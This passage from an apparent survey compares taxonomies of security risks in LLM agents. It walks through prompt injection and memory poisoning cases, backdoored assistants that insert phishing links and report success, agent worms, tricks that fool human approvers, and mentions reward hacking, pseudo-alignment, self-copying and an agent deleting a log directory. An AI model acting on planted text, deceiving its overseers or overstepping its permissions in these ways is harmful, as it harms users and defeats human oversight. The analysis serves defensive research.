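Attributes also conflict. Wing mentions giving up some accuracy for a fairer model, and notes that some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. Mostafavi discusses noise that protects memories but makes retrieval less precise, security checks that slow the agent down, and safety filters that block harmless commands. Most of these are conflicts between a trust property and usefulness, but two trust properties can also conflict. Keeping logs of an agent's activity, for example, improves accountability but reduces privacy.

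Suppose a clinic's agent manages appointments. A patient writes that she is pregnant and needs an earlier date, and the agent sends the confirmation, which mentions her pregnancy, to another patient. For accountability and explainability, the clinic needs a permanent record of her message, the stored notes the agent consulted, its reasoning and the email. Without that record, the clinic may be unable to tell whether the agent took a wrong address from memory or followed a planted instruction. For privacy, the clinic should remove sensitive details and clear the agent's context between sessions. But those details may be part of the evidence, and anyone who stole a complete log would have all of this information.

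The log's design adds to the difficulty. Mostafavi recommends a Merkle tree, which combines a short digital fingerprint of every record into a single value. If anyone changes a record, its fingerprint no longer matches. This exposes tampering, but it also prevents the clinic from simply editing the patient's message out of the log at her request. The clinic could keep only fingerprints in the permanent log and store the messages separately, in encrypted form, for a year before deleting them. During that year, investigators could find out what went wrong. Afterwards, they could confirm that the agent sent an email at a certain time, but probably not why. An attribute taxonomy makes this conflict easy to notice by listing the log under two headings with opposite requirements, but the clinic still has to decide how long to keep the messages.

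## Sorting by component

Mostafavi and Yu et al. both sort attacks by the part of the agent each one strikes, after first covering requirements. A component taxonomy sorts risks this way from the start. Its categories come from a diagram of the system, so anyone who can draw the agent can begin to use it.

### Six parts and four gaps

The 2024 survey by Deng and colleagues covers more than 100 papers, most of them from between January 2022 and April 2024. It sorts threats by position. Threats of "intra-execution" arise inside one agent, in its perception, brain or action. Threats of "interaction" arise when the agent deals with its environment, with other agents or with memory. Deng and colleagues tie these six parts to four "knowledge gaps", which are problems that researchers have not yet solved:

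- Users give unpredictable input over several steps (perception).
- The agent's internal workings are complex and hard to observe (brain and action).
- Agents run in environments that vary (environment).
- Agents deal with outside entities that they should not trust (other agents and memory).

The perception component turns the user's request, the developer's instructions and outside material into a prompt. An attacker can replace the user's goal by hiding an instruction in a web page. One defence keeps the original request and compares it with the current prompt, which helps the agent tell the user's words from outside text.

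The brain is the component that reasons, plans and chooses tools. Deng and colleagues describe an email assistant with a backdoor. When its user asks it to write to a friend, it adds a phishing link and reports that the task is finished. Developers can try to remove triggers from the training data, or remove the neurons that carry the backdoor. Deng and colleagues warn that these defences protect only the model, while attackers have more places to put a trigger in an agent, including the intermediate results of a task.

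The action component covers the use of tools. The agent may have more permissions than it needs and run a dangerous command without asking. ToolEmu, a testing system, imitates the tools in an isolated environment so that developers can see what the agent would do before it affects real systems. The reliability of the test depends on how accurately ToolEmu imitates the tools.

The environment includes simulated worlds, the developers' own test systems, computing resources and physical surroundings. An attacker could make an agent run tasks so heavy that other users get no service. Limiting each agent's resource use would help, as would an alarm for sudden spikes in use.

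Other agents can pass on mistakes as well as attacks. Common defenses are to have several agents vote or to check messages for misinformation. Deng and colleagues consider these measures rudimentary and worry that they could badly slow the whole system.

Their survey offers defenders the least help with memory. They cite an experiment in which five poisoned entries among a million were enough for attacks to succeed 90% of the time. Their chapter on memory gives no defence against this, although their closing recommendations call for safer retrieval.

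The gaps don't correspond exactly to the parts. Deng and colleagues use indirect prompt injection as their example of the gap about untrusted outside entities, which they link to other agents and memory. But they discuss it mainly under perception, which belongs to the gap about users, and again under action, where they count a malicious web page as a supply-chain threat. Each placement is defensible, since a hostile page reaches the agent's perception through a tool. Someone looking for every defence against indirect prompt injection would still have to read several chapters.

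### Where the agent ends

Other surveys draw the agent's boundary differently. Yu and colleagues count memory and tools as internal and have no separate part for perception, so they put prompt injection mainly under the brain. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) marks seven vulnerable points on a diagram: the user's request, perception, reasoning and planning, memory, the action interface, tool use, and the channel to the outside world. Kim and colleagues also count memory and tools as parts of the agent, but they sort attacks by how much access the attacker has.

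| | Deng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Outside the agent | Inside | One of seven points | Inside; poisoning it requires inside access |
| Tools | Calls to tools are inside, under action | Inside | Tool use and action are separate points | Part of the agent, but outsiders can poison them |
| Hostile web page | Perception, and again action | Mainly brain | Channel to the outside world | Attack by an outsider |

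The disagreement over tools is fairly small, and it has smaller consequences than the one over memory. Deng and colleagues put tool calls inside the agent, much as Yu and colleagues do. The remaining question is whether a tool that somebody else wrote and runs is part of the agent.

### One poisoned memory, several culprits

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent reads a supplier's email containing hidden text that tells it to remember that the firm pays this supplier without asking for confirmation. The agent saves this as a preference. Six weeks later, the supplier sends a false invoice, and the agent retrieves the preference and pays. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over long tasks, includes memory poisoning with the same two phases. Hidden prompts in emails, code comments or product descriptions plant the memory, and the agent later retrieves it when it would normally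 refuse to act.

If memory is external, the stored preference resembles a bad document from somebody else's archive. The blame falls mostly on the supplier and perhaps on whoever runs the archive. The natural defence is to inspect records as the agent retrieves them, and Yu and colleagues describe two methods for this. TrustRAG clusters the retrieved texts to separate suspicious ones from clean ones. RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers, so that a clean majority outweighs a few poisoned texts. Neither method would probably help the firm much, because its agent has only one record about how to pay this supplier.

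If memory is classed as internal, the agent wrote the bad record itself. Its developers then have to explain why an email could change the firm's payment rules, and the natural defence is to control what the agent writes to memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted candidate memories apart from trusted ones. Only the software around the model can promote a candidate, and it accepts only structured entries that carry little authority. A rule that waives payment checks should fail that test. This makes memory less flexible, since the agent can no longer trust its own free-form notes.

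Kim and colleagues' arrangement could mislead the firm in a different way. They list memory poisoning among attacks that assume access to the agent's internal parts, an assumption they call the strongest and less practical. A manager who read only that entry might give memory a low priority, even though the supplier needed only an email address to poison it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also cites MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary queries without direct access to the memory store. Kim and colleagues do cover attacks by email, but under indirect prompt injection, with corrupted memory as one possible result.

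The boundary between internal and external components influences the choice of defence but does not determine it. Yu and colleagues count memory as internal, yet most of the defences they found act when the agent retrieves a record or produces its answer. They recommend that future work protect the database itself, partly because this would let the agent respond faster.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) seems to offer a better guide to responsibility. It places the weaknesses behind memory poisoning in three layers: model capability, prompt design and system architecture. For example, models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and they lose track of where a sentence came from. Different people usually control the three layers. The purchasing agent's failure could involve the company that trained the model, the person who wrote the instructions about what to remember,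 and the engineers who let the model write to memory unchecked. Under this scheme, it matters much less whether memory is inside or outside the agent.

### Design choices for the whole system

Instead of starting from one part at a time, Kim and colleagues start from choices about the whole system. They rate an agent on seven scales, each running from least to most flexible:

- Input trust runs from no outside data to any outside data.
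- Access sensitivity runs from no private data to any private data.
- Workflow runs from a simple chatbot to steps that the model decides as it goes.
- Action runs from text only to changing files and running commands.
- Memory runs from none to storage that lasts across sessions.
- Tools run from none to arbitrary ones.
- User interface runs from plain text to interactive web elements.

Input trust, memory and tools largely determine how many ways an attacker can get in. Workflow affects how easily the model goes wrong, such as by following a planted instruction or acting on a hallucination. Access sensitivity, action and user interface determine how bad the result can be.

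An agent that reads any web page is easy to attack, but an attacker gains little if the agent sees no private data and can only return text. If the owner connects the agent to a mailbox, the same web pages become much more dangerous, even though the web reader hasn't changed. A review of the web reader alone would miss this increase in risk.

Kim and colleagues use EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to show how risks build on each other. A malicious document in an email entered through an untrusted interface. Its contents passed through the system that retrieves information for the model, and private data went to the attacker's server without the user having to click on anything.

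Kim and colleagues also argue against relying on single components because they find that existing defences address simplified threats. Developers can train a model to keep following its original instructions when later text contradicts them, but this training does not deal with a malicious tool whose result overrides another tool's result. Developers can also cryptographically sign a tool's description so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, but a search tool with a genuine description can still return a hostile page.

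In one published vulnerability in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, a web page could get the model to run code that overwrote a configuration file. When AutoGPT restarted, it would load the attacker's settings, and the attacker could take over the computer. The developers made the file read-only. This protects the file, but a malicious page can still hijack the model and use it for a different attack. Kim and colleagues examined five AutoGPT vulnerabilities and found that every patch dealt with downstream consequences and left open the paths by which hostile text steered the model or reached other parts of the agent.

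Five flaws in one program can't show how often local repairs fail, and a patch that prevents a takeover is worth having even if the cause remains. Kim and colleagues still recommend hardening models and tools, alongside other layers such as access controls, monitoring and limits on where data may flow. They also warn that layers can interfere with each other. A filter that cleans up incoming text might remove safety instructions that a later check depends on, and testing either part alone would probably not reveal this.

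### Do component labels isolate the parts?

Zhang and colleagues object that component taxonomies treat the parts of an agent as isolated and so miss dangers at the interfaces between them. This is too strong a criticism of Deng and colleagues' taxonomy, because half of its six headings are about interactions, and the chapter on action also has a section on what passes between the agent and its tools. The taxonomy gives less attention to interfaces inside the agent, with no heading for what passes from perception to the brain.

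The objection applies more strongly to the labels. Suppose a maintenance agent retrieves an outdated note saying that a folder holds only temporary files. It plans to free disk space and calls a tool that deletes the folder, which now contains customers' orders. Memory, brain and action would each be a reasonable label for this failure, but each leaves out most of what happened.

Using all three labels helps, but it loses the order of events. If a tool instead returned a false result, the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, and the agent saved that conclusion to memory, the labels would be the same. Yet the first agent needed a check before deletion, while this one would need a check before storage. With six parts, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered paths through three different parts. Many would never occur in practice, but six labels can't distinguish the ones that do.

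Deng and colleagues partly make up for this in their table of papers, which lists the source of the risk, the attacker and the attack's effect for each paper. These columns cover how an attack starts and ends, but not the steps in between. For the purchasing agent, the entry might read "memory, malicious supplier, false payment". It would not show that the model accepted an email as a source of company policy or that the payment tool required no approval.

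Adding a separate label for interfaces does not solve the problem either. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) records both the affected part and the boundary that an attack crosses, such as the one between an agent and a tool, but it states that its boundary labels do not show the order of the crossings. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, comes closer by representing recurring attacks as paths that end in a risk.

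Another remedy is to keep the list of components but also examine the agent as a whole. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) reviews an agent's layers one by one, then follows an attack from manipulated input through an action and stored data to the wider network of agents and tools. *ACaM* (2026), a method for modelling what an agent's parts can do, has a language model examine all the components together for patterns that no single component would reveal, such as a hidden route by which data could leave. A team could do the same on its own system diagram by drawing each component as a box and tracing an attack as a line through the boxes.

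### What the diagram helps with and what it hides

The main practical advantage of sorting by component is that it shows designers where to put each control. The firm with the purchasing agent could put a filter on incoming email, a promotion rule in front of memory and an approval step before payments. Because each control has a location, somebody can build it, test it and be responsible for it. The engineers could not have worked out where to start from a category such as "deployment" or "robustness".

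Sorting by component also shows where defences are missing. Yu and colleagues found notably little research on protecting tools, and Deng and colleagues had earlier reported a similar gap for supply chains. But having a defence for every component is not enough. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) points out that a guard on memory does not stop STAC, an attack built from sequences of tool calls. Similarly, a monitor that watches tools at run time does not prevent someone from poisoning a skill before the agent installs it.

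Some harm comes from combinations of permitted actions. An agent may be allowed to read salary files because it prepares the payroll, and to publish pages because it maintains the company's website. If it publishes the salaries, both tools have worked correctly and no component is clearly at fault. The obvious label, "action", leads an engineer to inspect those two tools, when the missing control is a rule about what information may pass from one to the other. Kim and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole run, and Yu and colleagues want research to move from single tool calls to chains of them.

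Supply-chain risks are also hard to sort by component because a diagram of a running agent does not show where its parts came from. Deng and colleagues discuss malicious plugins under action but models from untrustworthy providers under environment, because developers choose the model during development. A backdoor in such a model also belongs under brain. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) sorts threats to add-on skills by the phase where they originate, although many span several phases. Sometimes the supplier and the model both contribute. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under names that models tend to invent. The model's mistake would be fairly harmless if nobody had registered the name, and the package might find few victims if models didn't recommend it.

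A component diagram can also easily omit the people who supervise agents. Deng and colleagues treat the user mainly as a source of input. Yu and colleagues give users their own heading, but that section is mostly discussion because the relevant studies appear in other chapters. Yet an attacker can target the person who approves an agent's actions. In another AutoGPT vulnerability, a web page contained control codes that changed what the operator's screen displayed. The codes could hide a command or trick the operator into approving a malicious one, without the model having to obey a planted instruction. Kim and colleagues note that even without an attacker, too many approval requests can wear people down until they agree to everything.

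Adding categories can fix some of these omissions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* adds infrastructure, supply chain, and governance and oversight to the usual parts. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, include a category for governance and autonomy, though they sort attacks by their main distinguishing property and explicitly let categories overlap. Each addition makes the list more complete but less strictly a classification by component, because a human supervisor is not part of the agent in the way its memory is.

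A longer list of components would still not show how risks change when an agent becomes more independent. A wrong file name does more damage in an agent's delete command than in a chatbot's answer, but the fault is in the reasoning component in both cases. Kim and colleagues capture some of this difference with an action scale that separates agents that only answer from agents that run commands. But two agents with the same tools and memory can differ in whether a person approves each command. If the owner turns off those approvals, a mistake that someone might have caught takes effect immediately, but the component labels stay the same.

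## Sorting by level of autonomy

An autonomy-level taxonomy ought to show whether a person still approves an agent's actions, but the main proposals measure different things. Su and colleagues rank agents mostly by what they can do. Zhang and colleagues rank them by their components and by whether they work in groups. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank them by how much the user takes part. Only this last ranking would clearly change an agent's level if its owner turned off approvals.

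### Five levels of growing ability

In their June 2025 survey, Su and colleagues adapt a set of levels that Google DeepMind had proposed for general AI. They apply it to agents that work in digital environments, and they say which risks appear at each level:

- Level 1, partial autonomy: the agent follows fixed scripts and remembers nothing. Bots that answer frequently asked questions are an example, and the risk is low.
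- Level 2, conditional autonomy: the agent has a limited memory and can plan particular tasks, as Alexa and Siri do when they manage a calendar. Prompt injection appears here, along with attacks that exploit ambiguous wording.
- Level 3, high autonomy: the agent plans, acts and adjusts in a loop, using outside tools. AutoGPT is an example. The new risks are tool misuse, memory poisoning and plans that become unstable over long tasks.
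- Level 4, quasi-full autonomy: the agent reviews its own behaviour and changes its strategy. In a system called Reflexion, for instance, an agent writes itself new prompts after a failure. It may now learn to earn rewards without doing the job (reward hacking), or reinforce its own errors by remembering them as facts.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the agent has lasting goals, copes with any domain and shares human values. No such agent exists, so the example is Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. The main danger is pseudo-alignment, in which an agent looks cooperative but has other aims. It might also hoard resources, copy itself or manipulate people.

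Level 5 combines independence with good values, though an agent could have one without the other. Su and colleagues call agents at this level "value-aligned", yet their main concern there is misaligned agents. A fully independent agent with bad values has no obvious place in the scheme.

Su and colleagues also set the five levels against five abilities in a grid: perception, cognition, planning, decision-making and execution. Each of the 25 cells lists a failure, its cause and its effect. For execution, a person issues every command at level 1. At level 2 the agent may misuse a tool, and at level 3 its actions may diverge from its plan. At level 4 its control may extend across other systems, and at level 5 it may run in a loop that nobody outside can stop. The grid is more informative than the levels alone, partly because it draws on component taxonomies.

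The levels are a less reliable guide to when a risk begins. Su and colleagues put the exploitation of flawed rewards at level 2 in the grid, reward hacking at level 3 in a table of capabilities, and "strategic" reward hacking at level 4 in their description of the levels. These may be degrees of one problem, but they leave developers with three possible levels at which to start testing for it.

Su and colleagues recommend stricter defences as the level rises. At levels 1 and 2, human oversight, input rules and a short list of permitted actions may be enough. Level 3 also needs monitoring for unusual behaviour and a way to undo actions. For levels 4 and 5, they recommend firm limits on what the agent can do and formal verification of how it decides. They think fixed rules and manual intervention cannot keep an agent safe beyond level 2.

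### A budget for harm

Behind the levels is a formal model called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes something that makes one decision after another to earn rewards. The constrained version also limits how much harm it may do along the way. Su and colleagues write it as M = (S, A, P, R, C, d, γ):

- S is the set of possible states, such as which files are on a computer.
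- A is the set of possible actions.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.
- R is the reward for taking an action in a state.
- C is a set of cost functions, one for each kind of harm.
- d is the list of budgets, one for each cost.
- γ is a discount factor, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

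max over π of E_π[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

where the sums run over all time steps from t = 0, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. In other words, the agent should earn as much reward as it can without going over any of its budgets for harm.

For example, an agent that frees disk space might earn reward for every gigabyte and incur a cost of 1 whenever it deletes a file that somebody still needs. Its cost budget is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Deleting one needed file at step 0 and another at step 2 gives a total cost of 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, which is over budget however much space the agent frees. The model appeals to Su and colleagues mainly because a large reward can't make up for a broken safety limit.

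Each new capability changes a particular part of the model. Memory enlarges the state, which becomes sₜ = (oₜ, mₜ), where oₜ is what the agent observes and mₜ is what it remembers. Memory is updated by mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), so each version depends on the one before. A poisoned entry can therefore stay in the state and affect decisions until something removes it.

Tools let an agent take more actions, and the effects of those tools on the outside world are uncertain. Su and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, in which an AutoGPT agent had an ambiguous goal and access to a powerful command. Told to free disk space by cleaning up logs, it deleted the whole log directory and destabilised the machine.

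Planning and reflection both alter the transitions. A plan links many steps, so a small early mistake can lead to a much worse state later. Reflection changes the policy itself: πₜ₊₁ = F(πₜ, mₜ, oₜ). The agent's behaviour last month may therefore be a poor guide to what it does today. In one example, a customer-service agent notices that refunds end arguments quickly and gradually starts giving refunds to almost everyone.

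Other agents also change the transitions, because each agent's state now includes the messages it receives. If one agent in a team that runs computer infrastructure invents a shortage and reports it, the others may move their workloads and destabilise a system that was working normally.

The model helps explain why different capabilities need different defences, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular agent is safe. Su and colleagues name constraints such as "safe actuation" and "policy integrity" but give no formula for scoring them. The averaging also hides rare disasters. A 1% chance of losing 100 needed files has the same expected loss as the certain loss of one, though most companies would probably not regard these as equivalent. Discounting can also give too little weight to delayed harm, which the model is supposed to handle well. With γ at 0.9, damage at step 50 counts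 for about half a percent of the same damage now. A designer could choose a γ closer to 1, but the choice matters a great deal for memory poisoning.

Su and colleagues also propose an agent design that gives harm an adjustable weight, λ. When there is only one kind of cost, the agent picks the action with the highest value of Q_R + λ(d − Q_C), where Q_R is its estimate of the total reward, Q_C is its estimate of the total cost and d is the cost budget. It then changes λ by η(Q_C − d), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose d is 1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. A risky action offers a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, while a safer one offers 6 at a cost of 1. The agent takes the risky action first. λ then rises to 1.5, which lowers the risky action's score to 5.5, and the agent switches to the safer one, which still scores 6. In this example, the agent avoids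 the risky action only after taking it once, which would be too late if that action deleted a database. The design therefore needs its other safeguards, a simulation of each action's consequences and a filter that blocks unsafe plans before they run. Su and colleagues report no experiment with the design.

The formal model describes what happens when an agent gains capabilities, but it does not rank them. An agent can have tools without lasting memory, or exchange messages without reflecting on its past, so the five levels need a further argument for their order. The model also has no separate element for a person who approves actions, although a designer could represent approval by removing some actions from A.

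### Following a mistake through three tiers

Zhang and colleagues use three tiers of autonomy. An agent has cognitive autonomy (the "thinker") when it can reason, remember and plan. It gains executional autonomy (the "doer") when it can use tools to change something outside itself. Collective autonomy (the "society") arises when several agents divide up work and communicate.

The paper's main example is hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. A shipping company's agent might wrongly conclude that a port is closed on Sundays. At the cognitive tier, the agent tells an employee, who can check the port's website. At the executional tier, the agent has access to the booking system and cancels Sunday's shipment. At the collective tier, it also informs the agents that manage the warehouse, the trucks and the customer notices. They reschedule their own work and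 send further messages that mention the closure. An employee who then asks the four agents will find that they agree, although three of them are only repeating the first agent's mistake.

How far the mistake spreads depends on which agents communicate with each other. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which hierarchies with a manager coped better with faulty agents than flat groups or chains did. If the shipping company's agents report to a manager that checks port schedules, the false report of a closure may stop there. If the manager made the mistake, every other agent will receive it. A star-shaped network has the same weakness in its central agent.

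The tiers also make it easier to compare defences. For the cognitive tier, developers already have input filters, safety training and methods that separate instructions from data. For the executional tier, they have isolated test environments, limited permissions and logs for tracing an action to its source. Zhang and colleagues consider defences for the collective tier much less mature. Some researchers have proposed signing messages between agents or cutting connections to infected ones, but no complete system yet prevents a failure from spreading.

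Attacks are harder to assign to a tier. Zhang and colleagues put indirect prompt injection in the cognitive tier because the weakness lies there, even though the harm usually comes from a tool. But they discuss closely related attacks in the executional tier under the heading "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Their table of research lists one benchmark, InjecAgent, under both tiers.

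### Do the tiers measure autonomy?

Most people would say that a lone agent that trades shares for a month without supervision is far more autonomous than three chatbots that pass drafts to each other while a person approves every message. Yet the trading agent belongs to the executional tier, and the chatbots belong to the collective tier, which is supposedly a higher level of autonomy.

This odd result arises because Zhang and colleagues define the tiers by an agent's components and the number of agents. The cognitive tier covers the model and its memory, the executional tier adds tools, and the collective tier adds other agents. They claim that theirs is the first framework to sort agent threats systematically by degree of autonomy. That claim is hard to accept, because they discuss the levels Su and colleagues proposed earlier, and because the tiers mostly describe how far an agent's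 actions can reach. Reach is worth recording, but it differs from autonomy, since an agent's actions can reach far even when a person supervises every step.

The examples given for the collective tier show that it doesn't require sophisticated agents. Morris II is an experimental worm that spreads through email assistants. An assistant retrieves a hostile message while preparing a reply, the message makes it copy the same text into what it sends, and the next assistant does the same. In another attack, an email assistant infects a calendar agent. The agents in these attacks only need to read what another agent has written and pass some of it on. They don't need long-term goals or the ability to reflect on their past.

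This is an even bigger problem for the five-level scheme. In a table of capabilities, Su and colleagues say that communication between agents, and risks such as collusion and cascading failure, first emerge at level 5. But their description of level 4 already has agents coordinating, and the grid's level 4 entry for execution lists "inter-agent escalation" as a cause. The email assistants could easily belong to level 2 or 3. A company that took the level 5 label literally would leave these assistants unprotected against worms until someone built a level 5 agent.

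Zhang and colleagues make a different criticism of the five-level account, which is that it focuses on single agents and covers too little of the risks of agent societies. As a claim about coverage, this is only partly fair. Su and colleagues give one of their five subsections on new capabilities to communication between agents, and they extend the formal model to include it. They discuss false claims that spread from agent to agent, poisoning of shared memory, tampering with messages, infectious prompts, and groups that a few compromised messages can mislead. The last risk is close to the group polarisation that Zhang and colleagues say deserves more attention.

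The criticism is fairer when applied to structure. The 25-cell grid has no row for communication, and none of the five defence layers deals mainly with messages between agents. Su and colleagues also say little about how a network's shape affects the spread of errors. Zhang and colleagues give collective risks a chapter, with sections on collusion, infection and collapse. They were right to separate these risks from those of a single agent, even if "autonomy" is a poor name for the difference.

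### What the user has to do

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is its capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many powerful tools has low autonomy if it must ask before using any of them.

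To show that autonomy is a design choice, they take one agent and run it, on paper, at all five levels. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same. So does the request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT. Only the user's role changes:

| Level and role | What the user does | Control the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
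| 1, operator | Plans the research and asks for summaries or code | Decides the plan and starts or approves every action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Divides the work with the agent and edits its results | Can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | Comments on the plan and says which topics matter | Can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important steps | Can approve or reject consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
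| 5, observer | Receives the finished report | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

The level names are easy to confuse with those in the other five-level scheme. Su and colleagues use "consultant" for an agent at level 2, while this scheme uses it for a user at level 3. The two schemes can also rank the same system differently. A bot that answers questions from a script is at the bottom of Su and colleagues' ability scale, but it may work for months without anyone's involvement, which would put it near the top of this one.

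Feng and colleagues sort agents by autonomy level rather than listing attacks, so their scheme identifies risks only indirectly. At level 4, for example, a misaligned agent could gain more freedom by exploiting users who no longer check what they approve. At level 5, small errors can accumulate because nobody corrects them. The scheme's practical purpose is to set a limit on an agent's autonomy and tell other people what that limit is.

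### Certificates and how to test for them

An autonomy certificate is a proposed digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The autonomy case is an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

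Evaluators could use the level to decide what to examine. They might focus on long-term planning in an agent at level 4 or 5, and on whether an agent at level 2 or 3 asks for help at the right moments. Feng and colleagues also warn against giving small differences in level too much weight. The risks are similar if a level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent can do so after one click of approval.

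One proposed test, an assisted evaluation, starts with the agent working alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a helper approves or rejects its actions, as a user would at level 4. The helper becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches that rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. This can take five rounds, so evaluators may prefer to start at the level they expect.

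The test doesn't fit the definition well because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. That depends heavily on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent that never asks before acting would fail the first round and could get a low autonomy rating even though it deletes files without permission. A competent agent that normally consults its user but carries on when nobody answers would get the highest rating. A better test of the limit might give agents tempting opportunities to act without permission and record whether they do, regardless of how well they complete the task.

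The word "user" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues deliberately count an AI as a user if it makes the initial request. A level 1 agent could therefore take all its orders from a level 5 agent, with no person involved in any of its decisions. The level 1 agent's certificate would be accurate, but a buyer who read "user as operator" would probably imagine a human. For a multi-agent system, someone would have to certify the whole system as well as each agent in it.

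### An older objection to fixed levels

Engineers were debating autonomy levels long before language-model agents existed. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of such levels for drones and other unmanned systems. It found the levels "not particularly helpful" to designers and recommended that the US Department of Defense (DoD) abandon them.

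The task force criticized levels mainly for drawing attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator share the work, and for wrongly suggesting that a vehicle operates at a single level for a whole mission. A drone may steer itself while a person controls its sensors, which puts it at two levels at once. The division of work may also change when the drone meets bad weather or a new target. The task force proposed a new framework that examines each design by asking who in the chain of command uses the system, how the work changes over the mission, and what the designers give up to gain autonomy. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated both the task force's definition of autonomy and its call for the new framework.

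The Defense Science Board focused on designing useful military machines and wanted the Defense Department to use more autonomy, but its objections to autonomy levels still apply fairly directly to AI agents. Su and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe mainly what the machine can do, a focus the board's task force criticized. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with the user. The other objection still partly applies to their work, because one agent's autonomy can vary by task. An office agent may sort mail without asking, request approval before replying to a customer, and leave payments to a person.

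The best defense of autonomy levels is that they help people match oversight to the stakes. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for expert work where an error could be costly or have legal consequences. They recommend level 4 for tasks with many small decisions, where constant questions would tire the user and a wrong choice would do little damage. They would mostly limit level 5 to closed environments, such as simulations. A manager can understand and apply this advice without studying how the agent works.

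Both sides can be right if the levels apply to functions instead of whole agents. The office agent could have a limit of level 5 for sorting mail, level 4 for replies and level 1 for payments. This would meet the task force's objection, and the manager would still know where a person has to be involved. Feng and colleagues already partly do this by letting users at level 4 choose which actions need approval. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a single level, and somebody has to update the list as the agent's tools change.

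### Same level, different risks

Autonomy levels are a poor guide to when a flaw entered an agent. Zhang and colleagues put BadAgent, which plants a backdoor through training data, under tool abuse because the agent eventually misuses a tool. They put research on backdoors in language models' training under memory corruption, though they acknowledge that it concerns the training stage. Someone looking for ways to protect training data would have to search two tiers. Su and colleagues list hidden triggers under perception at level 4, although an attacker could plant one in the model of a much simpler agent. Certifying an agent's autonomy level wouldn't necessarily expose the flaw either. If a trigger makes an agent stop consulting its user, and the evaluators never use that trigger, the agent will pass as level 3.

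Two agents at the same level can also pose very different risks. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that moves money between bank accounts may both ask for approval before important actions, which puts them at the same level, but an attacker would much rather control the second. The ability levels have the same problem, since level 3 includes both agents that can only search the web and agents that can run any command on a server. The seven design scales of Kim and colleagues would separate these agents because they record access to private data and the power to change things.

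Finally, an agent's autonomy may change within a single day. A programmer might check every command in the morning, get tired of it and allow all commands after lunch. If the agent then reads a hostile web page, it might run the attacker's code unchecked. Its classification under the ability levels and the three tiers would be the same as in the morning. Feng and colleagues would recognise a move from one user role to another, but a certificate records only the highest level allowed, which might already cover both ways of working. An investigator would need to know the approval setting when the command ran, and a label assigned in advance can't record that.

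## One attack under each taxonomy, and taxonomies that combine axes

The four taxonomies are easiest to compare when applied to the same attack. This example is fictional, but researchers have demonstrated each kind of step in it separately. A housing association uses an agent to arrange building inspections.

1. The agent reads an inspection report from an outside surveying firm. Hidden text in the report claims that the association allows the firm to receive tenants' records.
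2. The agent summarises the report and saves this claim in its memory as a fact about the firm.
3. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to book the firm for another building. The agent retrieves the claim and emails the firm a list of tenants, with their phone numbers and the dates when they will be away. Nobody has authorised it to do so.
4. The agent passes the booking to a second agent, which schedules visits. The message includes the false claim, and the second agent saves it too.

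*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer-service agent reads hidden text in a receipt, approves a fraudulent refund six weeks later and passes its contaminated notes to a billing agent. Chu points out that the first session's log records a routine support ticket and the second's records a routine refund, so neither contains evidence of the whole attack. The housing association would have the same difficulty because its agent first wrote a note and later sent an email, both of which it does every day.

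### Four labels for the same attack

| Taxonomy | Label | Defence the label suggests | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Deployment | Protect the running agent; the model needs no retraining | The three weeks between the planted claim and the email |
| Attribute | Privacy, with truthfulness or security for the planted claim | Keep tenants' records away from unapproved recipients | The report, the stored note and the second agent |
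| Component | Perception, memory, action and other agents | Filter documents, vet notes, restrict email, check messages | The order of the steps |
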